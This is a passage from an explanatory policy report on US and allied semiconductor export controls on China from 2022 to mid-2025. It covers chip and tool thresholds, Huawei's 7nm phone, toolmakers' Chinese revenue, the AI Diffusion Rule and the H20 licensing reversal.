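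CSIS pointed to a different problem with limiting link speed. The performance lost to slow links would grow as models and chips improved, and Huawei could build its own chips with links as fast as it liked. At some point a Chinese company might prefer a slower Huawei processor with fast links to an Nvidia chip with deliberately slow ones. How soon that happened depended on how many good chips SMIC could make for Huawei, which in turn depended on the tool controls.

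### Dutch and Japanese controls

Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States only in 2023, when Japan's new controls took effect in late July and the Dutch ones in September. The Dutch government also gave companies until 1 January 2024 to ship orders it had already licensed. Chinese chipmakers therefore had between nine months and more than a year after the US controls of October 2022 to buy from the two countries.

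A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The figures leave out spare parts and components. One industry source told CSIS that Japanese firms were "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue" from complete machines and that Korean firms were doing the same with parts. The source's industry has an interest in complaining about foreign rivals, but the account agrees with the customs data.

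The new allied controls also had gaps in them:

- The Dutch controls covered EUV and only the best immersion DUV machines. The licence requirement began with ASML's NXT:2000i, so older models such as the NXT:1980i stayed on sale, although fabs can make 7nm chips with these too.
- Both governments required licences without saying clearly when they would refuse them, so an outsider could not tell whether an application from an advanced Chinese fab would fail.
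- Neither had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or of the US limits on citizens' work. A company might be able to supply China through a subsidiary elsewhere.

CSIS offers a precedent for the last of these. When Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, suppliers moved some production to subsidiaries in South Korea or formed joint ventures with Korean firms, according to a World Bank analysis. Neither move broke Japanese law.

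The delay undercut the American strategy. American toolmakers had long warned that foreign rivals would take any business they lost, and those rivals were free to do so for much of the first year. In its rule, BIS had addressed allied action only in general terms, saying it would replace its unilateral controls if other governments agreed on joint ones.

### Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate60 Pro, a 5G smartphone. American controls had earlier cut Huawei's phone business off from 5G chips and helped shrink its phone sales from 240 million in 2019 to a forecast of 30 million for 2023. The new phone's main processor was the kind of chip those controls were supposed to keep from Huawei. HiSilicon had designed it, and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had made it at 7nm.

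Chinese state media took the phone as proof that American sanctions did not work. Republican members of Congress told the Commerce Department that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed", and another group of members alleged that SMIC had broken US law by making chips for Huawei. Sullivan declined to comment on the chip until the government knew more about it. CSIS found the surprise in Washington almost as worrying as the phone, because Chinese executives had discussed such a product publicly in July.

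CSIS regarded the chip as real progress for SMIC, but attributed it mainly to what the United States and its allies had let SMIC buy before the October 2022 rules. SMIC was already selling simpler 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier. It had worked on the improved process behind Huawei's chip since at least early 2020. The 2020 listing had let it buy most of the equipment it needed, and TSMC had shown in 2018 that a fab could mass-produce 7nm chips without EUV.

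The consulting firm SemiAnalysis took a harsher view, arguing that SMIC was still getting equipment by deception, buying machines for 28nm production and using them for 7nm. That was technically plausible, since much of the equipment works for both. But CSIS's industry sources disagreed with one another. One called diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said that third parties diverted parts but not complete machines. CSIS could not settle the matter, but it concluded that SMIC must have used some American equipment, since every 7nm fab in the world does, and that Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software.

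The phone's importance also depended on how many chips SMIC could make. One industry source put SMIC's combined 14nm and 7nm capacity at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third going to 7nm. About half the chips on each 7nm wafer worked, against 76 percent for TSMC at the same node in 2017. Low yields raise the cost of each chip, but a government can cover it. CSIS calculated that 35,000 7nm wafers a month would cost about $4.2 billion a year at TSMC's price of $10,000 a wafer. If SMIC used that many wafers for AI chips, it could make perhaps 10 million a year even at low yields.

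The phone is therefore strong evidence against the hope of pushing Chinese chipmaking back to a level less advanced than 14nm, but much weaker evidence against the aim of a larger US lead. SMIC made progress at 7nm, but McGuire assessed more than two years later that, without EUV machines, it had still not got past that node at scale.

The memory maker YMTC is a cleaner test of what unilateral American controls could do, because BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022 with a presumption of denial for everything under US jurisdiction. The listing soon forced YMTC to shelve a 232-layer NAND product. The company had been preparing since 2019, with more than 800 staff working full-time on replacing American suppliers. By autumn 2023, newspapers reported that subsidies, better Chinese tools, and Dutch and Japanese machines had given it the confidence to restart advanced production.

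### The October 2023 rules

BIS revised the chip rule in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. It removed transfer speed from the thresholds, although it told one commenter that it had kept this measure. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, whatever its transfer speed. The table shows how both rules apply to the four Nvidia chips, based on Nvidia's specifications.

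| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP per mm² of chip | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 19 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19 | Not controlled | Controlled |

With a limit on TPP alone, Nvidia could still have sold smaller chips, each below 4,800, and customers could have bought more of them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with non-planar transistors. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. A version a third of the size would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density. It would still be covered, because the new rule applied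 to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

BIS created a second, less strict tier for data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company could sell these to China without a full licence if it notified BIS first and the government raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, needed no licence under this entry if their TPP was below 4,800, and more powerful ones could be sold through the same notification process. Data-centre chips with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2 fell outside both tiers, and Nvidia soon designed the H20 to fit within those limits.

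The 2023 rule also extended the chip licence requirement to several dozen countries besides China. BIS said it had credible reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. Applications to export to the added countries generally had a presumption of approval unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also asked cloud companies to comment on possible further rules on renting out computing power, such as a duty to check customers' identities.

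Two companion rules came out with the chip rule, according to a summary in the National Law Review. One added companies to the Entity List, including Biren and Moore Threads, which design AI chips in China. The other revised the tool controls. It expanded the short list of deposition equipment to include more kinds of machine, such as etching tools, and covered some older ASML lithography machines that the Dutch controls had missed. Any American content made such a lithography machine subject to US rules if it was going to an advanced Chinese logic fab, unless the exporting country already controlled it. Washington had earlier asked the Dutch government to restrict ASML's best machines, and now it claimed authority over some of the others itself.

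## 2024 to January 2025: worldwide limits on chips, gaps in the limits on tools

After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia could no longer sell China its A800 or H800, but Chinese fabs bought more foreign tools than ever. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has the fullest record of these purchases, based on sales data the committee obtained from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with these five companies in fiscal 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, and accounted for 39 percent of the companies' revenue. McGuire puts the three American companies' share of that spending at over $20 billion, ASML's at over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron's at over $5.5 billion.

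Annual reports show when the surge reached each company. The table gives China's share of revenue by fiscal year, which ends in June for KLA and Lam, October for Applied Materials and December for ASML.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% |

Tokyo Electron's share in 2024 was 44 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), which gives the committee's slightly lower figure of 36 percent for Applied Materials.

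China's share of ASML's sales almost doubled in 2023, while its share of the American companies' sales fell slightly and did not jump until 2024. Some toolmakers told the committee that they filled a backlog of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 because other customers had cut their spending in 2023. That explains some of the timing, but not why Chinese buyers wanted so much lithography equipment in particular. China bought 26 percent of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. McGuire counts 90 machines sold to China in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

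After the Dutch government stopped sales of ASML's best immersion models, Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Dutch control changed which machines Chinese fabs bought but did not reduce how many. Buyers said the NXT:1980i machines were for older kinds of chips, but they can also make 7nm chips. ASML told the committee that its immersion machines could reach 3nm to 5nm only with advanced etching and deposition tools, and that the yield would probably not justify the cost.

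For four of the toolmakers, 45 percent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from firms that were on a US restriction list by February 2025. The committee counts firms on the Entity List, an investment blacklist or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, along with their known affiliates. Five listed firms were top customers of every toolmaker. The US added three of them, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, to the Entity List only in December 2024, although the committee had publicly linked them to Huawei that October.

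Lam's figures suggest how its business in China moved as the lists grew. Firms already on a list provided 29 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from firms on a list by February 2025 rose from 39 percent ($1.7 billion) to 59 percent ($3.7 billion). The committee suspects that Lam moved sales from restricted fabs to new ones taking over the same work. A list of names will always miss companies too new to be on it, and the committee does not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

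### Allied rules on fabs, servicing and parts

In McGuire's comparison, American and allied rules matched on tools that needed a licence for all of China but differed on the other three points. The table shows the rules after the 2024 changes.

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan | What Chinese buyers could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any buyer in China | Licence for over three dozen kinds of tool that only advanced production needs | Closely matching lists | Older immersion machines, and tools that serve old and new nodes alike |
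| Advanced fabs | Licence for every product, including basic supplies | Licence for certain further tools | Most other Dutch and Japanese equipment |
| Servicing | No on-site or remote help from Americans without a licence | Few limits | Maintenance by foreign engineers |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Most large toolmakers on the Entity List | Limits only on parts specially designed for tools under country-wide control | Japanese subsystems in place of American ones |

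The last gap matters because toolmakers often design a machine to accept the same subsystem from several suppliers, so a Chinese toolmaker that cannot buy an American pump or power generator may be able to fit a Japanese one. The servicing gap keeps existing lines running. ASML also applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but ASML did not need US permission for most of what it shipped from the Netherlands.

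To measure how much foreign firms had replaced American suppliers, the committee counted sales to Chinese companies that were on a US list at the time of sale. The three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to such companies in 2024, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than three times the two firms' 2022 total.

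Not all of those sales were business the Americans had lost. No American company makes lithography scanners, so most of ASML's sales did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials, but its $1.23 billion was only about 6 percent of what Lam, Applied Materials and KLA sold in China that year. That is a rough guide to what they lost, since it doesn't account for smaller Japanese and Korean suppliers, Chinese toolmakers, or sales that Tokyo Electron would have won anyway. According to Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. tightens curbs on China's access to AI memory, chip tools*, the American toolmakers' lobbying focused particularly on sanctions on Huawei's suppliers. The three companies argued for months that American limits would hurt American industry unless allies adopted comparable ones. That argument supports either stricter rules for foreign firms or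 looser ones at home.

Companies had also found a way around the limits by manufacturing abroad. According to McGuire, overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers could sell some equipment to Chinese fabs on the Entity List without a licence, even though their parent companies could not.

### The December 2024 rule

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before President Biden left office, BIS published its largest set of changes in over a year. It said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it aimed to slow China's development of AI with military uses and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. The changes covered 24 more types of chipmaking tool and three types of software, added 140 organisations to the Entity List, and limited sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the whole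 of China for the first time.

HBM was an obvious omission from the earlier rules. Huawei designed its own AI processors but bought the memory for them abroad, mostly from Samsung, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. CSIS also cites an estimate that memory makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The legal text, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), defines the limit by "memory bandwidth density":

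density = data moved per second (GB) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and BIS presumes denial if the buyer is Chinese. Every HBM product on the market exceeded that level. HBM2, which dates from 2016, reaches about 2.8, because a stack of about 92 square millimetres moves about 256 gigabytes a second. BIS created an exception for stacks below 3.3 so that American and allied companies could still send them to packaging plants in China owned by other American or allied companies. Measuring bandwidth per unit of area closes the same loophole as performance density does for processors.

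The HBM limit does not apply to memory already mounted on a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, which carried HBM3, while Huawei could not legally buy HBM3 for its Ascend chips. That fits a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips, but BIS justified the limit as a way to slow Chinese AI.

BIS aimed the tool provisions partly at the multiple-pass printing that SMIC had used to reach 7nm without EUV machines, and cited the technique in the regulations as a reason for adding some of the new tools. It also restricted advanced equipment for making the vertical connections through a stack of memory chips, since banning HBM sales would achieve little if Chinese firms could buy the machines to make HBM.

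To stop companies from selling through foreign plants, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule. The 2020 version covered chips made on American machines. The new one covers machines that contain such chips, and BIS warned sellers to presume that any chip inside a tool had involved American equipment somewhere in its production. The rule comes in two parts:

- The first applies to the most advanced tools, whoever in China buys them.
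- The second applies to a much longer list of tools, but only if the buyer is one of 16 companies with a special mark ("Footnote 5") in their Entity List entry. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), nine of these were new to the list and seven were already on it.

An American toolmaker shipping from Malaysia now needed the same licence as one shipping from California, but a Japanese or Dutch toolmaker shipping from home did not, because both countries were among the 33 exempted. Hawkins reports that Biden officials had raised the idea of applying American rules to Tokyo Electron and ASML during months of talks with Tokyo and The Hague, but did not do so. BIS reasoned that these governments belonged to the multilateral control regimes and could restrict key tools themselves. Commerce Secretary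 Raimondo told reporters that the controls needed allied support to be effective.

According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, Germany received an exemption despite having resisted alignment with US rules, while South Korea and Singapore did not receive one. CSIS lists Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel among the other countries without an exemption. Shares in American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers rose around the announcement because the package was milder than earlier drafts. ASML expected no direct material effect on its business in 2024.

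McGuire believes the new rule worked, because toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese fabs slowed in the three months after December. But the committee data he cites mainly cover ASML and Tokyo Electron, which were largely exempt. The committee could not tell whether their sales had fallen permanently or only been delayed until later in the year.

The rule also came late. Reuters reported in July 2024 that HBM was a likely target, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August. Companies did not have to comply with many of the rule's provisions until 31 December. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Holland & Knight, 2024). A week after the rule, it opened an anti-monopoly investigation of Nvidia.

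### CXMT and other omissions

The most important company missing from the Entity List was CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker and one of only two Chinese companies that CSIS thought had a credible path to advanced HBM. The administration had considered listing CXMT and Shenzhen Pengjin High-Tech, a chip-equipment company, but decided against both. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) noted that subsidiaries of Huawei and CXMT were also missing.

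A senior official told reporters that BIS had chosen companies trying to develop advanced chips and had not focused on ties to any one firm. This does not explain well why BIS left out CXMT, which was openly planning to make HBM2. The explanation also fits badly with the rule, which cites links to Huawei as a reason for listing some companies.

DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported another reason CXMT was kept off the list. Its sources in China's supply chain said Japan had played a crucial part. Tokyo Electron is a major supplier to CXMT, according to Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls 'Under Pressure From Japan'*. CSIS called the DigiTimes report unconfirmed, and the unnamed Chinese sources may have had reasons to stress divisions among the allies. CSIS's own explanation was that toolmakers found CXMT's orders too attractive to turn down, as its capacity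 had reportedly grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. The two explanations could both be true. Greg Allen of CSIS told ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that the rules came out of negotiations among US agencies, American industry and allied governments. American industry and the allied governments both had an interest in CXMT's orders.

The end-use rule could still limit sales to CXMT, because it required a licence for American supplies to any Chinese plant making advanced DRAM. BIS also rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM to cover stacked memory. But because BIS had not listed CXMT, each seller had to judge what a particular CXMT plant produced. In January 2025 the Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies, TrendForce reported, but that list does not restrict exports.

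BIS was trying to deny China HBM while letting a likely producer of it, XMC, expand under supervision. It put XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC, on the Entity List, but at the same time created a licence exception for restricted fabs that were not yet making advanced chips. Only XMC was eligible. The exception allowed sales of older equipment if the seller notified BIS 45 days ahead, reported each installation and confirmed every year that the machines were not making advanced chips. CSIS identified XMC as Huawei's main partner for making HBM, and as perhaps the most important channel through which YMTC had obtained American tools despite being on the Entity List itself.

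### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

The 2020 rules were supposed to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In early November the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments of AI chips to China.

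Officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two, so the stock was enough for about a million chips. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 with Chinese production. SemiAnalysis, which the House committee cites, thought Huawei's stockpiles could raise the number of 910Cs to 800,000, before a memory shortage cut it to around 300,000 in 2026. One Taiwanese company's failure to check its customers may thus have given Huawei more AI processors than several years of smuggled or diverted tools did.

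TSMC makes whatever design a customer sends and cannot easily see where the chip will end up. BIS's answer in January 2025 was to change what a foundry (a fab that makes chips for other companies) had to assume. Under the foundry rule (BIS 2025), a foundry must presume that any processor made at 16/14nm or below with non-planar transistors is a restricted AI chip. It can set the presumption aside in three main ways:

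1. The designer is a company that BIS has approved or treats as authorised, and it states that the chip falls below the limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company makes the same confirmation.

BIS chose a transistor count because a packager can estimate it from the silicon without relying on the customer's description. An Nvidia A100 has 54 billion transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors is unlikely to match either. The limit rises at later dates for chips without HBM. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List the same day.

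The foundry rule is a stricter kind of control than any BIS imposed on toolmakers. A foundry had to treat an unknown customer's advanced chip as forbidden until a trusted party vouched for it. A toolmaker selling equipment that works at both old and new nodes could generally ship to an unlisted Chinese fab unless it knew of advanced production there, though the December rule added eight warning signs that sellers had to investigate.

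### Did the tool controls cost too much or achieve too little?

Some critics think the tool controls damaged American companies for little gain. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad American limits, which allies did not share, led Chinese fabs to design American suppliers out of their production lines. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites New York Fed research that found affected American firms avoided even unrestricted Chinese customers and did not form new relationships in allied countries to make up for the loss. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) objected much more to limits on chips than to limits on tools that China could get nowhere else.

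American toolmakers' Chinese revenue reached record levels in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they lost the Chinese market in these years. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market did rise, from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, but Beijing had set targets for domestic lithography machines in 2015, long before the broad controls. In a report covered by Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024), Allen concluded that even lifting the controls would not persuade China to stop replacing American equipment. The critics have a stronger case that the controls sped up this replacement. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that they clearly did, and a fab that fears losing its supplier has a reason to accept a worse domestic machine.

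Toolmakers had also told investors that they could manage without China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2022 that excluding China would not change the company's 2030 outlook much, because customers would build the fabs elsewhere. KLA's chief executive made a similar point. But these remarks were meant to reassure shareholders, and the companies grew more dependent on China afterwards, so by 2024 a full ban would have cost them more in the short term.

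McGuire and the House committee make the opposite complaint, that the gaps let China build up the capacity the controls were supposed to prevent. Their best evidence is the 2024 purchases of immersion machines, which can produce chips for years. In response to the industry's argument about Chinese self-reliance, the committee says partial controls help Chinese toolmakers by letting them replace one foreign machine at a time while learning from busy fabs full of imported equipment. It says a ban on everything would force them to replace every machine at once, with fewer customers to learn from.

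That argument is plausible but untested, and acting on it would go well beyond the controls' stated aim. A ban on all tools for 300mm wafers, which the committee and McGuire both want, would also affect ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The gaps had not defeated the controls by the end of 2024. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7nm wafers a month, according to CSIS, but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. McGuire estimates that the leading foreign manufacturers' advantage over China widened from two generations in 2019 to three. The controls held back the most advanced production, but Chinese fabs accumulated equipment that could weaken the controls later.

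### The AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024, smuggling and foreign data centres had become the main worry about chips. CSIS cites reporting on at least eight smuggling networks in China, each with deals worth over $100 million. Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore rose from under $1 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024. This rise does not by itself show smuggling, because customers often use Singapore for invoicing and have the chips sent elsewhere.

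On 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | No limit on quantity |
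| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | A national cap, with larger allowances for approved companies |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. A trusted company from a middle-group country could build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. Large cloud companies from the top group could apply for a single worldwide approval, but they had to keep at least 75 percent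 of their AI computing power in top-group countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. The rule also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful closed AI models.

Besides stopping chips from being diverted to China, the caps were meant to keep the largest AI training centres in the United States and close partner countries. They were also meant to make other governments accept American security standards in return for more chips.

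Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, objected that the administration had drafted over 200 pages of regulation in secret and was trying to control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The second objection was exaggerated, because the rule made allowances for gaming chips and small orders. Oracle's Ken Glueck had warned a week earlier that the plan would shrink American companies' world market for chips by 80 percent and hand it to China. That figure is hard to reconcile with the final rule, because the United States and its 18 partners bought most of the world's AI chips. Chinese competition in the middle group was a real but distant risk, because Huawei could not make enough chips for its own customers, and the length of that shortage would depend on the tool controls.

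Governments objected mainly to the group they were placed in. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally, complained about being in the middle group.

Six weeks earlier BIS had ranked many of the same countries differently. Poland and Switzerland were exempt from the American rules on foreign-made tools but faced a cap on AI chips. South Korea and Taiwan could buy unlimited chips but needed American licences to sell many of their own tools to China. BIS could defend the Korean and Taiwanese cases, because a country can be a safe place for AI chips and still be a likely source of replacement tools for Chinese fabs. The Polish case is harder to explain, because Washington trusted Poland to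 run its own controls on chipmaking tools but not to buy more than 50,000 AI processors. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the chip rule, but two days before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

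## April to August 2025: the H20 chip is banned, then allowed

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Nvidia's H20 was the best AI chip an American company could sell in China without a licence. His administration stopped the sales in April, agreed to allow them again in July, and in August asked for 15 percent of the proceeds. Over those months officials changed their explanation of why the chip mattered, although the chip itself stayed the same.

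### A chip built to fit the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 around the October 2023 rule and had samples ready within weeks. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both of the rule's measures. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts the chip's speed at 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a figure that already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a data-centre chip of the same density would have required advance notice to BIS.

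The other measure was performance density, or TPP divided by chip area. The H20 is a cut-down H100, which has a chip area of 814 square millimetres. If the H20 has the same area, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

| Measure | H20 | H100 | Level at which the 2023 rule applied to a chip like the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | 2,400 |
| TPP per mm² | about 2.9 | about 19 | 3.2 |
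| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | None |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | None |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | None |

To make the H20, Nvidia had cut the H100's processing power by about 85 percent and added more and faster memory. This made the H20 a poor choice for training large models from scratch but a good one for inference, which means running an already trained model. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to load the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results from all the text so far. Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, a ChinaTalk essay, that the processor spends much of this time waiting for data. It uses only about 10 percent of its computing power while generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training.

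If a model's parameters fill 70 GB and the chip is serving one user, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and the H100 about 49 times (3,400 ÷ 70), so the H20 generates text about 18 percent faster. Somala reports a similar advantage of 20 percent, as do Patel and colleagues. The advantage does not hold for every task. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found a way to cut the stored results by over 90 percent. When the chip has less to read, processing power matters more for short and medium-length texts.

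BIS wrote its limits when developers made most of their progress by training on more chips. By early 2025, they were also using inference to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering, so a chip that was good only at inference was worth more to a leading developer than it had been in 2023. Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, and most probably went to China.

### The April licence requirement

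On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing to investors (2025), the government's stated reason was that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, which the 2023 thresholds had left out. AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308, needed a licence too. A Commerce Department spokesperson said only that the department was acting on "the President's directive to safeguard our national and economic security" (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

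The supercomputer concern was based on an existing rule, which since 2022 had required exporters to get a licence for chips going into a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach BIS's threshold of 200 petaflops and fit in about 15,000 cubic feet, well within its size limit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, or some 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. To stay legal, they would have had to divide the chips among nearly 500 separate clusters, which no company would do because it makes no engineering sense. The think tank also suspected that Tencent had already crossed the threshold, because the company's published instructions for one large model mentioned H20s. This evidence is weaker, since the instructions covered only fine-tuning, a later stage of training.

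The same calculation would have given the same result when the H20 went on sale. Between then and April 2025, DeepSeek's cheap models sharply increased Chinese orders, and inference became more important. Either change is a legitimate reason to revisit a threshold.

The date suggests that the trade dispute with China was another motive. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent on 9 April, shortly after China had put seven rare earths on its export control list. The administration had also been wavering. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had reportedly attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with Trump to ease concerns about the chip. On the day of the notice, the US public broadcaster NPR reported that officials had backed off from restricting the chip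 after the dinner.

Nvidia first estimated the cost at $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later booked $4.5 billion. In its results for the quarter to 27 April, it reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the notice and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. BIS had imposed the restriction by notifying companies directly and never published a rule, so it could also lift the restriction without publishing one.

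### Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licensing system. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Nvidia had been among the rule's most vocal opponents, and Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions and trade risk, observed that the official reasons matched the industry's.

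Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and BIS promised a replacement. But the announcement did not change the law, and the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the rule was still in the regulations because BIS had not yet published a formal notice. In the meantime, companies had to rely on a press release to know which parts of the regulations BIS would not enforce.

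Kessler presented the decision as a way to share American AI with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". That was compatible with the H20 ban, since Washington could allow sales to friendly countries and still block them to China. But the approach was vulnerable to diversion through third countries, which the rule's caps had been meant to limit. BIS replaced the caps with guidance on spotting diversion and on the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had developed them in violation of those rules. In mid-May, the administration was therefore both denying chips to China and trying to keep Huawei out of foreign markets.

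### The July reversal

On 11 June a senator asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the administration was trading chips for rare earths. Bessent replied, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals*, 2025). As evidence he cited the new control on the H20, which he called "a very upper-end chip". But two days earlier a senior official had said Washington was willing to lift controls on certain chips in return for Chinese minerals.

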